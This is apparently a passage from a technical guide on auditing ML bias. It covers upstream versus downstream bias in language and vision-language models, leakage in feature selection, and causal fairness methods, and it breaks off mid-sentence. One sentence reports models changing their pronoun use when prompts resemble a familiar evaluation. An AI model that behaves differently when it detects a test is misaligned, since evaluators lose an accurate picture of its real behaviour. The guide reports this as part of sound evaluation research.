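Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether biases in the language model RoBERTa carried over when they fine-tuned it for two tasks. In the first, the model predicted which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography. They measured downstream bias as the model's true positive rate for biographies with "she" relative to its rate for those with "he". The true positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the model identified correctly. They measured upstream bias as how strongly RoBERTa preferred "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse".

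The second task was to detect toxic comments, and the downstream measure was the false positive rate for comments that mentioned each of 50 identity terms. For the upstream measure, RoBERTa completed sentences about each group, and another model scored how negative the completions were.

The upstream and downstream measures correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. To test whether one caused the other, Steed and colleagues changed the model before fine-tuning. They added random noise to its word embeddings, replaced all its weights with random ones, or, for the occupation task, subtracted the part of the embeddings associated with gender. These changes altered upstream bias considerably but usually had little effect on downstream bias. After the gender correction, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose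 biography used "she".

A regression then compared the influence of the pretrained model with that of the fine-tuning data.

| Task | Change in the pretrained model's bias | Associated downstream change | Change in the fine-tuning data | Associated downstream change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Preference for "she" falls by 0.3 on a log scale | Relative true positive rate rises 0.5% | 10% more "she" biographies in an occupation | Relative true positive rate rises 6.5% |
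| Toxicity | Negative sentiment rises by 0.1, one standard deviation | False positive rate rises 3.7% | 10% more toxic mentions of a term | False positive rate rises 6.3% |

The fine-tuning data therefore explained most of the downstream bias, but changing those data in simple ways didn't remove it. When the researchers balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same, correlating at 0.94 with the original pattern. When they deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, the pretrained model's biases still correlated at 0.93 with the original ones. With random starting weights, the same deletion reduced the correlation to 0.09.

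That last comparison shows that pretraining did carry bias into the adapted model, even though the upstream score predicted that bias poorly. The most likely explanation is that the pretraining web text and the fine-tuning data contain the same stereotypes, so a model can learn them from either. Removing the bias from only one source would then change little, and models pretrained on similar web text may end up with similar downstream biases whatever their upstream scores. The comparison is weaker for toxicity than for occupations, because the model with random weights was only 67% accurate at detecting toxicity, against 94% for the pretrained one.

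Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the study with another language model, BERT. Balancing the pronouns in the fine-tuning data failed again. Pronoun counts had been a proxy for the way people wrote about men and women, and balancing them left other words that indicated gender in the biographies. The researchers therefore searched for words that BERT represented similarly to "he" or "she", checked them by hand, and deleted the top 75. This reduced downstream bias for every occupation.

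### When repairs to the pretrained model carried over

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) had more success with upstream bias mitigation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while penalizing it for relying on identity terms or for encoding attributes such as dialect. They then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned the model on a second dataset without the penalty.

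The table gives some of their results for hate speech on two online platforms, Gab and Stormfront, and for coreference. The hate-speech figures are sums of the gaps in false positive rate over many identity terms, measured on test sentences made from templates. The coreference figures are differences in F1 between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that don't. Lower is better in both cases.

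| First dataset, then second | Second dataset only | Both, no penalty | Both, penalty on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab, then the other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Biographies, then coreference | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

The repair worked best when both datasets came from the same source. When they came from different platforms, most of the improvement came from training on a second hate-speech dataset, and the penalty added only a little. For coreference, the penalty helped, but the model was still more biased than one never trained on the first dataset. Freezing the repaired layers to preserve the repair made the bias worse in two of three tests. Jin and colleagues warn that teams may still need to measure bias on the downstream task.

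*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) also supports cautious optimism. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained three language models to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. For Llama 3.1, the average difference between the two probabilities fell from 56 percentage points to 6. The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune the repaired and original models to predict income, employment or credit risk. The repaired models were fairer in 23 of 27 comparisons.

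However, many of the gains were small. On the census income data, the difference between men and women in Llama's rate of high-income predictions fell only from 30.8 points to 30.3, although the upstream bias had almost disappeared. On a small credit dataset, one of Llama's fairness measures worsened from 0.13 to 0.24. A model can therefore have an upstream bias score near zero and still show a large downstream gap.

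Jin et al. and Arzaghi et al. may have had better results than Steed et al. because they trained the model's behavior on questions close to the later task, instead of adjusting its word embeddings. Both groups compared each model with a repaired version of itself, so their results are a reason to try a repair but don't show that a team can rank unrelated models by their bias scores.

### Vision-language models

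*From Global to Local* addresses the ranking question using 29 CLIP models that differ in design and training data. Its first experiment tested whether a model's bias was the same throughout a dataset. For each model, the researchers measured how often the five captions it ranked highest for an image included the right one, and how much this rate differed between genders and between skin tones. They measured these differences across a collection of 4,614 images of people (global bias) and within clusters of similar images (local bias).

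| Cluster | Rank correlation of gender bias with the whole collection |
|---|---|
| Watermarked photographs | 0.59 |
| Music | 0.29 |
| Walking | 0.16 |
| Sports | −0.01 |
| Guitars | −0.12 |

Only the first correlation was statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole collection had the highest bias on images with guitars. Some clusters may have had little more than 100 images, so chance probably explains part of the disagreement. Even so, a team building a product for sports photographs would learn almost nothing from a ranking based on the whole collection.

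In the second experiment, the researchers took ten of the models, with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each to the same language model. They froze CLIP and the language model and trained only a small network between them, so that the combined system could write captions and answer questions about images. They then calculated 28 correlations between upstream and downstream bias, covering MaxSkew and other measures, several attributes and both tasks. None was statistically significant, although chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 28 tests. The strongest correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

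With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But a moderate relationship wouldn't much help a team choose between two or three models. The direction of a gap was no more predictable than its size. A CLIP model that did better on images of lighter-skinned people before adaptation didn't consistently do so afterward.

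The researchers attribute the lack of correlation to training the connecting network, which they say pulls every CLIP model toward the representation that the frozen language model requires. They compared which images each model represented as similar. The average agreement between models rose from 0.940 before adaptation to 0.994 afterward, and its standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003. This fits their explanation, because nearly identical models leave little difference in bias to predict. However, the small remaining differences could still involve gender or skin tone, and the bias the models share may not be low.

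### What the theory guarantees

These results seem to conflict with mathematical work on fair representations. *From Global to Local* cites a proof by Shen and colleagues that fairer representations lead to fairer results on later tasks, and work by McNamara and colleagues showing that this relationship should be predictable.

A simple guarantee of this kind follows from the definition of total variation distance. Let d be that distance between the representations of two groups. Any yes-or-no classifier that receives only the representation divides all possible representations into those it flags and those it doesn't. By definition, d is the largest difference in probability that the two groups can have on any such division. Therefore

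difference between the groups' rates of being flagged ≤ d

If d is 0.05, no classifier built on the representation can flag one group over 5 percentage points more often than the other, whatever the task. The same argument applies to false positive rates if the auditor calculates d using only examples whose true label is negative.

The guarantee holds only if the representation is frozen. Full fine-tuning changes the representation, and LoRA usually does too. The guarantee also no longer applies if a developer gives the classifier an extra input, such as a postcode.

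The auditor must also measure d on people who resemble those the model will serve. The CLIP clusters show how much a measurement can depend on the choice of images.

Common upstream scores also don't measure d. WEAT compares average similarities between chosen words, and two groups can have equal averages while a classifier still tells them apart easily. This helps explain why Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation even though they froze the embeddings. Training a classifier to recognize the group comes closer, but, as with dataset classification, its accuracy gives only a minimum for d, so an auditor can show that d is large but can't easily prove that it is small.

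A large d may also be unavoidable in a useful representation. In the invented skin-lesion dataset, where the clinics' malignancy rates are 10% and 60%, any representation that allows a perfect diagnosis must have a d of at least 0.5 between the clinics, so the guarantee permits a difference of 50 points or more. Calculating d separately for malignant and benign lesions avoids this problem. Even then, a large d only means that an unfair classifier is possible, and the team's classifier may be fair.

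### Prompted and instruction-tuned models

Many teams now adapt a language model by writing instructions in a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. This should make bias after adaptation easier to predict, and at first sight it does. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) studied four language models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. For each of 40 occupations, it measured how much more often a model chose that occupation as the meaning of "he" than of "she", once from the model's raw word probabilities and again after prompting the model with a multiple-choice question. The two sets of measurements correlated at 0.94 or more for every model.

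For other attributes, correlations ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also preserved the pattern. For gender, the correlation between the versions before and after tuning was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Itzhak and colleagues likewise found evidence that instruction data influence cognitive biases less than pretraining does.

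However, the 0.94 describes the pattern of occupations within one model. If a model links "carpenter" with men before prompting, it will probably do so afterward, but the size of its bias and its rank among the models can still change. Averaged over occupations, the bias of the largest Llama model fell from 22.0% to 9.9% after prompting. Falcon started out less biased than the smaller Llama model (29.5% against 36.9%), but after prompting they were about level (28.2% and 27.8%).

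Sivakumar and colleagues also used the same sentences and the same measure before and after adaptation, and earlier researchers had found the strongest correlations under those conditions. The correlation also depended on the prompt. When the researchers began the prompt with false statements that reversed the stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men, the correlation fell from 0.98 to −0.62 for the smaller Llama model but was still 0.87 for Falcon.

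The prediction fails when the downstream task is a realistic decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models on Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and some common. In one test, the models estimated the chance that a person with each surname had attended a prestigious university or school. In another, they scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid. The applicants' records were identical except for the name.

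Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, but it scored applicants with the two kinds of surname almost the same. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, at 7 points, and was the only model with a nominally significant preference for applicants with elite surnames, though the preference was tiny. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, far from significant.

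Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and since almost all the effects on decisions were close to zero, there was little for the associations to predict. The main set of records also came with explicit scoring rules, which left little room for a stereotype to matter. A vaguer task might have produced more bias. The result is good evidence that a strong stereotype doesn't always affect a decision, but it doesn't show that stereotypes never do.

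*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) gives a reason for that caution. In several models, a user's gender, race and socioeconomic status affected the internal representation of how expert the user was, even when the models' answers showed no difference between groups. Directly altering those representations changed the answers, including in a hiring task. The bias could therefore emerge under conditions that an ordinary test doesn't cover, but because the alteration was artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

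Another weakness of standard bias tests as predictors is that models may respond to the format of the test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that models used "he" less and "they" more when prompts resembled a familiar evaluation. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares contrived tests of this kind with more realistic uses. The model that scored best on the contrived tests was the least biased in realistic use no more often than would be expected by chance.

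### How to use an upstream score

If a team will use the pretrained model without adapting it, an upstream score may already measure bias on the real task. For a company that uses CLIP to search photographs of people, MaxSkew measures bias in the results customers will see, provided that the test photographs and descriptions resemble the company's own.

If the team will adapt a model, its upstream bias score is most useful for deciding what to test afterward. Steed and colleagues and Sivakumar and colleagues both found that the groups or occupations with the most upstream bias tended to have more downstream bias in the same model. If RoBERTa completes sentences about a group with unusually negative words, the test set for a toxicity filter built on it should include comments that mention that group. The test set should also include groups with low upstream bias, because the correlations were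 far from perfect and the fine-tuning data can add new biases.

A team shouldn't use bias scores from pretrained models to choose between them. It could test whether the scores predict bias after adaptation for its own task by adapting a range of models and comparing their scores with the results, but it could then choose using those results directly.

A small test can be enough to measure bias in the adapted model on the target task. For a toxicity filter, 500 harmless comments per group would measure a false positive rate of 10% to within about 2.6 percentage points. The comments should come from the website where the filter will run, and the test of a prompted model should use the prompt the team plans to deploy. If the model will take actions, such as rejecting an application or booking an interview, the test should record those as well as its answers. *AgentFairBench* (2026) argues that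 a model can treat groups equally in its text and still act differently toward them.

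## Checking feature selection for features that reflect the sample

A feature list is usually short and readable, so an auditor can examine it variable by variable before a team reuses it. The auditor looks for variables that were selected only because of which examples happened to be in the source sample.

### How a skewed sample chooses a feature

Suppose a developer turns each image in the invented skin-lesion dataset into a row of variables. One variable records which clinic supplied the image. Another records whether the lesion has an irregular border, which 60% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones have at each clinic. The developer wants to keep only one variable and ranks them by mutual information with the diagnosis.

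In the dataset, 43% of the 2,800 lesions with an irregular border are malignant, compared with 11% of the other 7,200. Knowing whether the border is irregular reduces the uncertainty about the diagnosis by about 0.08 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces it by about 0.15 bits, so a filter keeps the clinic tag and discards the border feature.

| | Clinic tag | Irregular border | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
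| Mutual information with the diagnosis | 0.15 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Sensitivity and specificity in the dataset | 60%, 90% | 60%, 80% | |
| Sensitivity and specificity in the population | 20%, 80% | 60%, 80% | |
| AUC in the dataset | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| AUC in the population | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Specificity is the share of benign lesions that a rule leaves unflagged. In the population, the tag is no better than chance, while the border works as well as before.

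A wrapper has the same problem, because it compares predictions on held-out images from the same two clinics. It selects the tag if it can keep only one variable, because the tag has the higher AUC. If it can keep two, it selects both the tag and the border, and the resulting model does worse in the population than a model that uses the border alone.

LASSO, the usual embedded method, also fails. A strong enough penalty sets every coefficient to zero, and as the developer relaxes it, the variable most correlated with the label enters the model first. The tag's correlation with the diagnosis is 0.50 and the border's is 0.36, so over a range of penalties LASSO keeps only the tag.

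### Choosing features before setting test data aside

Feature selection can also pick a feature by chance, especially when there are far more variables than examples. Developers with few examples often estimate a model's error by cross-validation, in which they use each part of the data in turn to test a model trained on the rest. If they have already used all the data to choose the features, the test examples have influenced the model, a form of data leakage that makes the estimate too optimistic.

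Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) gave the classic demonstration in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*. They used 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumors and 22 normal, with measurements of 2,000 genes. They shuffled the labels so that no gene could really predict them, then used a linear classifier to repeatedly discard the least useful genes.

When they chose the genes using all the samples, cross-validation gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes, and about 10% with only eight. When they repeated the selection in every round without the held-out samples, the error was 40% to 45%, as it should be for meaningless labels. If the genes were independent, the best of 2,000 irrelevant ones would typically have a correlation of more than 0.4 with 62 random labels. Choosing genes before cross-validation keeps these chance correlations, so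 the genes seem to predict the labels of the held-out samples too.

The bias was smaller with the true labels but still mattered. For another selection method, the uncorrected error on the colon data was 6.5% with three genes, while the corrected estimate was about 15%. For a leukemia dataset, the uncorrected error was 0% and the corrected estimate was about 5%.

*Measuring bias when using cross-validation in radiomics* covers models that use numerical features from medical scans. Across ten public datasets, it found that selecting features too early could inflate AUC by up to 0.15. It estimates that 10% to 15% of radiomics studies that rely only on cross-validation make this mistake.

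As of May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 41 papers that had found leakage in 30 fields, affecting 648 studies in total. The count covers every kind of leakage, including having no separate test data, so it can't show how often feature selection was to blame, or what proportion of studies have leakage. Jerdee (2025) writes in *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews* that nobody has robustly measured how widespread such errors are.

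The mistake is easy to make. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* re-examined a published model based on gene activity and suggested that leakage had inflated the model's results. The researchers admit they made the same type of error in their own validation study before a reviewer caught it. An auditor should therefore ask for the selection code and check that selection runs separately inside each round of cross-validation.

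### Batch effects are clinic tags in another form

Correct cross-validation removes the advantage of features that look useful only by chance, but it does not remove the advantage of the clinic tag, because the training and test data share the same skew. DataEval's *Data Leakage* treats this as a separate type of leakage, in which the training and test data are properly separated but the test data come from the wrong population.

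Laboratory data can contain batch effects, which are differences between samples caused by processing them on different days or machines. If most of the samples from patients with a disease were processed in one batch, a selection method may keep genes or proteins that differ between batches, and an auditor could not tell this from their names.

*Age-Associated Plasma Protein Signatures and Proteomic Age Estimation* avoided early selection by ranking proteins only within the training part of each split. Its model used 50 features and estimated people's ages with an average error of 8.9 years in repeated cross-validation. But the paper notes that random splits don't separate the batches, so this figure doesn't show how well the model would do on a new batch. Leaving out a whole batch at a time would test this better.

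Correcting for batch effects can itself cause leakage if developers do it on the pooled data. *Biomarker-based machine learning for malignant transformation in oral potentially malignant disorders* names three genomic studies that chose genes before cross-validation. One had also removed batch effects from the whole dataset first. Both steps should use only the training data in each split.

### Selecting again on resampled data

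An auditor can find lucky features by repeating the selection on many bootstrap samples and counting how often each feature reappears. To compare two lists of the same length, the auditor should allow for the features they would share by chance:

agreement = (number shared − number expected) / (length of list − number expected)

Two random lists of k features from p candidates share k²/p features on average. For lists of 10 from 100 candidates, that is one feature, so lists that share six have an agreement of (6 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 0.56. Identical lists score 1, and random ones score about 0.

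Low agreement suggests that the selected features depend on which examples are in the sample. Ambroise and McLachlan expected a round of cross-validation to select at most a few of the genes selected from the full dataset. The predictions can still be good, because several correlated genes may carry the same information and a model could use any of them. But another team shouldn't treat the list of genes as a discovery about the disease.

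High agreement is weaker evidence because resampling can't remove a bias that the whole sample shares. In each bootstrap sample from the invented dataset, about 20% of the images come from clinic B, and about 60% of those are malignant. The tag's 0.07-bit lead over the border is more than eight times its standard error, so the tag would rank above the border in practically every sample.

A stable method can even do worse than choosing features at random. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* found this for two ways of ranking genes, relative entropy and Bhattacharyya distance. Both kept choosing genes with low activity and a few extreme values, because a gene got a high score when an extreme value happened to fall in only one class. The choice barely depended on the labels, which explains why it was both stable and inaccurate.

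### Selecting within each site

Repeating the selection separately at each clinic reveals the problem with the tag. Every image from clinic A has the same tag, so the tag cannot help predict the diagnosis there. The same applies to any variable that differs between the clinics but is constant within each one.

Comparing the other features between sites requires more care. The border has the same relationship with malignancy at both clinics, but some common statistics suggest otherwise:

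| Irregular border | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malignant lesions that have it | 60% | 60% |
| Share of benign lesions that have it | 20% | 20% |
| Share of lesions with it that are malignant | 25% | 82% |
| Mutual information with the diagnosis | 0.05 bits | 0.12 bits |

The last two rows differ only because malignancy is more common in clinic B's images. An auditor who required equal scores at both clinics would reject a sound feature. When the disease causes the feature, as here, it makes sense to compare how often the feature occurs among patients with the same diagnosis. When the feature helps cause the outcome, as smoking does for lung cancer, it is more natural to compare the outcome rate for each value of the feature.

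With 800 malignant lesions at clinic A and 1,200 at clinic B, a difference of more than about 4.4 percentage points in the first row would be hard to explain by chance. But an auditor who tests 100 sound features this way should expect about five to exceed the threshold by chance. If a site is small, the test may detect only very large differences.

A feature can also pass because the sites share a bias. If both clinics place a ruler beside suspicious lesions, the ruler will predict malignancy at both. More sites help only if some of them collect data differently, so the auditor should ask how each one does it. It also helps to select features on all sites but one and test them on the one left out, repeating this for every site.

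### Looking for an attribute that the developers removed

Even after developers drop a protected attribute, such as race or sex, the remaining features can act as proxies for it. *Fairness-Aware Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the familiar example of a postcode that indicates race. Similarly, image size or lighting could act as a proxy for the clinic tag.

Checking features one at a time can miss combinations that identify where the data came from. Suppose clinic A always uses a flash with its old camera and never with its new one, clinic B does the opposite, and each takes half its images with each camera. Flash and camera type are then each equally common at both clinics, but together they identify the clinic every time.

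The simplest joint test is to train a classifier to predict the missing attribute from the selected features and measure its AUC on held-out data. This is the detectability test applied to a feature list. The classifier must be able to learn combinations of features, as a set of decision trees can, because an ordinary linear model would miss the cameras. For a diagnostic model, the auditor should also run the test separately for each diagnosis, as in G-AUDIT.

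Xing and colleagues address a similar concern during feature selection. Their method, which uses no labels, favors features that preserve the pattern of similarities between examples and penalizes features that reproduce similarities in the protected attributes. It can protect only against attributes that someone has recorded and listed. If the clinic isn't listed, the method treats differences between clinics as part of the pattern to preserve.

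Once a model is trained, a more direct test is to examine how it uses the features. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calculates each feature's contribution to each prediction, then trains a second classifier to guess the protected attribute from those contributions. This can detect a model that favors a group on one feature and penalizes it on another, leaving the overall rates equal. Ferrara treats successful guessing as proof of unequal treatment. That seems too strong for an audit, because the contributions depend on the feature values, and a legitimate feature may differ between groups.

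Ferrara's thesis also includes a test for rankings whose scoring rule is secret. It removes what legitimate features explain from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then checks whether the remainders are related. The result depends on which features the auditor considers legitimate, a problem that also affects the causal methods.

### Causal feature selection

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among examples with the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) uses tests for conditional independence to decide which features developers can add to a dataset without adding bias. The user names the protected attributes and the "admissible" attributes, through which the protected ones are allowed to influence a decision. For example, a lender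 may accept that gender affects the type of loan people ask for, and still use loan type in its decisions.

Under their definition, a classifier is fair if changing the protected attribute, while holding the admissible ones fixed, would not change the distribution of its predictions. Researchers can rarely make such a change in reality, so the method, SeqSel, looks for features that should satisfy the definition:

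1. It keeps a feature that is independent of the protected attributes given some subset of the admissible ones.
2. From the rest, it keeps a feature that is independent of the label given the admissible attributes and everything kept in step 1.

Features from step 2 can reveal the protected attribute, but an ideal classifier would not use them. Galhotra and colleagues found that some of these features did contribute to their models' predictions, so the guarantee for step 2 is weaker in practice than in theory.

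They tested the method on medical spending, German credit applications, the census income data that ETSI also used, and COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. A classifier that used all the features was the most accurate and the least fair. Using only the selected features made predictions much fairer with little loss of accuracy. In the census data, the mutual information between sex and income, given the admissible attributes, was 0.03 for the recorded labels and 0.01 for the predictions.

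Those admissible attributes included occupation, so the method allows any income gap that comes from men and women having different occupations. Someone who considers that gap unfair would get a different list of features. In COMPAS, the researchers observed that an admissible attribute was correlated with race, which affected the classifier's fairness.

Running many tests also creates errors. In artificial data with 1,000 records, SeqSel wrongly dropped about five harmless features out of 500 candidates, and about 47 out of 1,000. A faster version, GrpSel, tests a group of features at once and splits the group in half only if the test finds a dependence. It wrongly dropped none with up to 900 features and fewer than five with 1,000. On the German credit data, it needed 81 tests instead of 525.

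Small samples cause the opposite error. A conditional-independence test assumes independence unless the data provide enough evidence against it, so a harmful feature can pass because there are too few examples. An auditor should check how strong a dependence must be for the test to detect it, perhaps by adding an artificial feature with a known link to the protected attribute.

Both versions also assume that every independence in the data reflects the causal structure and not a coincidence. This assumption fails in cases like the flash and the cameras, where two features reveal an attribute only in combination, so it's sensible to run the joint classifier on the final list anyway.

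The theory also assumes that the label doesn't cause any other variable. Medical data often violate this assumption because a disease causes its signs. If an auditor used SeqSel on the invented dataset, with the clinic as the protected attribute and no admissible attributes, it would discard the best feature available, an irregular border. The border appears in 24% of clinic A's images and 44% of clinic B's because clinic B supplied more cancers, so it fails step 1. It also predicts the diagnosis, so it fails step 2. The border would pass a test of whether it is independent of the clinic among lesions with the same diagnosis.

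### Selecting without admissible attributes

Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that there are no clear criteria for choosing admissible attributes, and that different choices can make the same feature look fair or unfair. Their method, FairCFS, replaces the choice with a calculation based on Markov blankets. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once the values of the variables in the blanket are known, no other variable helps predict the original one.

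FairCFS finds the Markov blankets of the label and the protected attribute. It considers only features in the label's blanket, which should be enough for accurate predictions. It keeps a feature outside the protected attribute's blanket if the feature is independent of that attribute given the attribute's blanket. It keeps a feature in both blankets if conditioning on some subset of the protected attribute's blanket makes the feature independent of the attribute.

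The rule for features outside the protected attribute's blanket has a problem, because its test should exclude nothing except through sampling error. Every such feature is, by definition, independent of the attribute given the blanket. Suppose race affects where people live, and where they live affects their income. Income can pass the test because it is independent of race given the postcode. But if the final model uses income and not the postcode, information about race can still reach its predictions.

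FairCFS often reduced measured gaps anyway. Ling and colleagues compared it with eight other methods on seven datasets, and this table gives some of their results with logistic regression. The gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The middle column covers six causal methods that ignore fairness.

| Dataset | Records | Other causal methods: accuracy, gap | FairCFS: accuracy, gap |
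|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 72–73%, 11–26 points | 70%, 1 point |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 68%, 20–24 points | 57%, 4 points |
| Credit card clients | 30,000 | 81%, 3–4 points | 78%, 0 points |
| Student performance, mathematics | 395 | 91–92%, 13–14 points | 92%, 14 points |

Ling and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable, but on COMPAS it fell by about 10 percentage points. On the credit card data, another type of classifier was only 37% accurate with the features FairCFS selected, compared with 71% to 72% with features from the other causal methods. They explain that FairCFS had removed many features connected with gender, and important information was lost with them.

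The zero gap on the credit card data also needs checking, because SeqSel's features gave the same zero gap and exactly the same accuracy, 77.88%. This would happen if both models gave everyone the same prediction, which would make them useless despite the zero gap. An auditor can test for this by comparing the accuracy with that of always predicting the more common label.

On the smallest dataset, whether FairCFS improved fairness depended on the classifier and the measure. Ling and colleagues attribute its weaker results on small datasets to unreliable independence tests.

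### Scoring accuracy and discrimination separately

Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, give each feature two scores instead of a pass or fail. The accuracy score for a set of features X is the information about the label that would be lost without them, given the protected attribute A and all the other features. The discrimination score is

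SI(Y; X, A) × I(X; A) × I(X; A | Y)

The first term is the shared information, which is what X and A both reveal about the label Y. The second is the mutual information between X and A, and the third is the same quantity among examples with the same label. The score is the product of the three terms, so it is zero if the features are unrelated to the label, unrelated to the protected attribute, or related to the protected attribute only through the label.

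To score a feature, the method adds it to every subset of the other features and takes a weighted average of the resulting changes. This average is the feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a joint result among its contributors. The final score is accuracy minus α times discrimination, where the user chooses α.

The method gives the right answer for the invented dataset if the auditor treats the clinic as the protected attribute. The border has an accuracy score of about 0.06 bits and a discrimination score of zero, because it is unrelated to the clinic among lesions with the same diagnosis. The tag has an accuracy score of zero, because it adds no information once the clinic is known, and a discrimination score of about 0.06. The border therefore ranks first for any positive α.

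COMPAS is a less clear case. Khodadadian and colleagues used 5,334 records of Black and White defendants, each with five features and a label for whether the defendant was arrested again within two years.

| Feature | Accuracy score (thousandths) | Discrimination score (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offenses | 36.1 | 5.0 |
| Length of stay in jail | 18.3 | 2.3 |
| Age | 17.9 | 6.1 |
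| Gender | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Severity of charge | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Age and prior offenses were the strongest proxies for race, and removing either one from a neural network's inputs made its predictions the least biased. But prior offenses were also the most useful feature, and the scores don't determine how to weigh that usefulness against the bias. The accuracy and discrimination scores are also on very different scales, so discrimination has almost no effect on the ranking when α is 1, while an α of about 2,900 cancels age's accuracy score. An auditor who receives a list from this method should ask for α and check how the list changes as α varies.

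Feature selection scores are calculated as if the recorded label were correct. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behavior, a feature that predicts arrests will score well even when it partly predicts policing rather than behavior.

The method also requires the frequency of every combination of features, attribute and label. The five COMPAS features give 432 combinations, with about 12 records for each. Twenty yes-or-no features would give more than a million combinations before counting the label, so the full calculation is practical only for short lists of features.

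### Reusing a feature list on other data

A source dataset can lead developers to drop a good feature as well as keep a bad one. Suppose a sign removes 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis in patients over 70 and none in younger patients. If 5% of the source patients are over 70, the sign removes only 0.015 bits on average, and a filter will probably discard it. In a target population where 40% are over 70, it would remove 0.12 bits on average.

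Alvarez, Berendt and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptive Decision Trees*, adjust feature selection for this kind of difference. A decision tree selects a feature at every split, usually the one with the largest information gain:

gain = H − P(left) × H(left) − P(right) × H(right)

H is the uncertainty about the label before the split, H(left) and H(right) are the uncertainties in the two branches, and P(left) and P(right) are the shares of examples that go to each. An ordinary tree calculates all of these from the source data. The adapted tree uses shares from the target population, taken for example from census tables, and re-estimates the label rates with them. It doesn't need labeled examples from the target if an expert can name a feature whose relationship with the label is about the same in the source and the target.

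The method assumes covariate shift, which means that the two populations differ only in their mix of features, and people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in both. Alvarez and colleagues tested it on census data from the 50 US states. They trained decision trees in each state to predict whether people on low incomes had public health coverage, then tested them in every state, making 2,500 pairs of training and test states.

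The adapted tree was more accurate than the ordinary one in 48% of pairs of states, equally accurate in 26%, and less accurate in the rest. On average, it recovered 16.6% of the accuracy lost by training on data from another state. When the relationship between a key feature and the label was similar in both states, it recovered about 25%, or 17.5% when given only the distributions of pairs of features in the target state. It also narrowed differences between men and women after a standard fairness correction.

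These are modest gains under fairly favorable conditions. The researchers used target labels to choose that key feature, which a team without labels couldn't do. They also found that the covariate-shift assumption generally didn't hold across the states. Most features were distributed similarly, but their relationship with health coverage often differed considerably.

Adjusting the shares wouldn't remove the clinic tag. Clinic B supplies 20% of the images in the invented dataset and 20% of the patients in the population, so the tag's distribution needs no correction. The malignancy rate at clinic B changes from 60% to 20%, but the method assumes that such rates stay the same.

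Galhotra and colleagues simulated a change of this type by altering how strongly the protected attribute affected the label through particular features in the test data. The features that SeqSel and GrpSel had chosen still gave equal error rates between groups, while methods that repair the training data became less fair, by up to 15%. The simulation kept the causal structure the same, but the structure might differ at a new hospital with different procedures.

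Neither experiment tests a fixed feature list chosen on one team's source data and used in another team's model, so the gains and losses in that situation could differ. A team can check its own case with fairly little effort, even without labels, by comparing how often each feature occurs at each site. In the invented example, 44% of clinic B's images in the dataset show an irregular border, but only 28% of its patients in the population have one. This would suggest that the dataset contains too many cancers from clinic B.

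A small labeled sample is better. Among 250 target patients, about 50 would have malignant lesions, and the tag would flag about 20% of them (with a margin of error of 11 percentage points), far below the 60% it flagged in the source. The team should choose patients who weren't in the source dataset, since any overlap would cause leakage. *Don't push the button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2025) reviews how leakage can arise in transfer learning.

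The target team can use the same sample to find features that the source team discarded by mistake, but only if it still has data on them. Anyone who publishes a feature list should therefore include every candidate's rank and its scores at each site, so that others can decide which discarded features are worth collecting.

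## Judging how far a clean audit can be trusted

A clean audit is good evidence only if the audit would probably have caught the bias. Let p be the auditor's estimate, before the audit, of the probability that a dataset has a certain bias. If the audit detects that bias with probability d and raises a false alarm with probability f, then after a clean result the probability that the bias is present is

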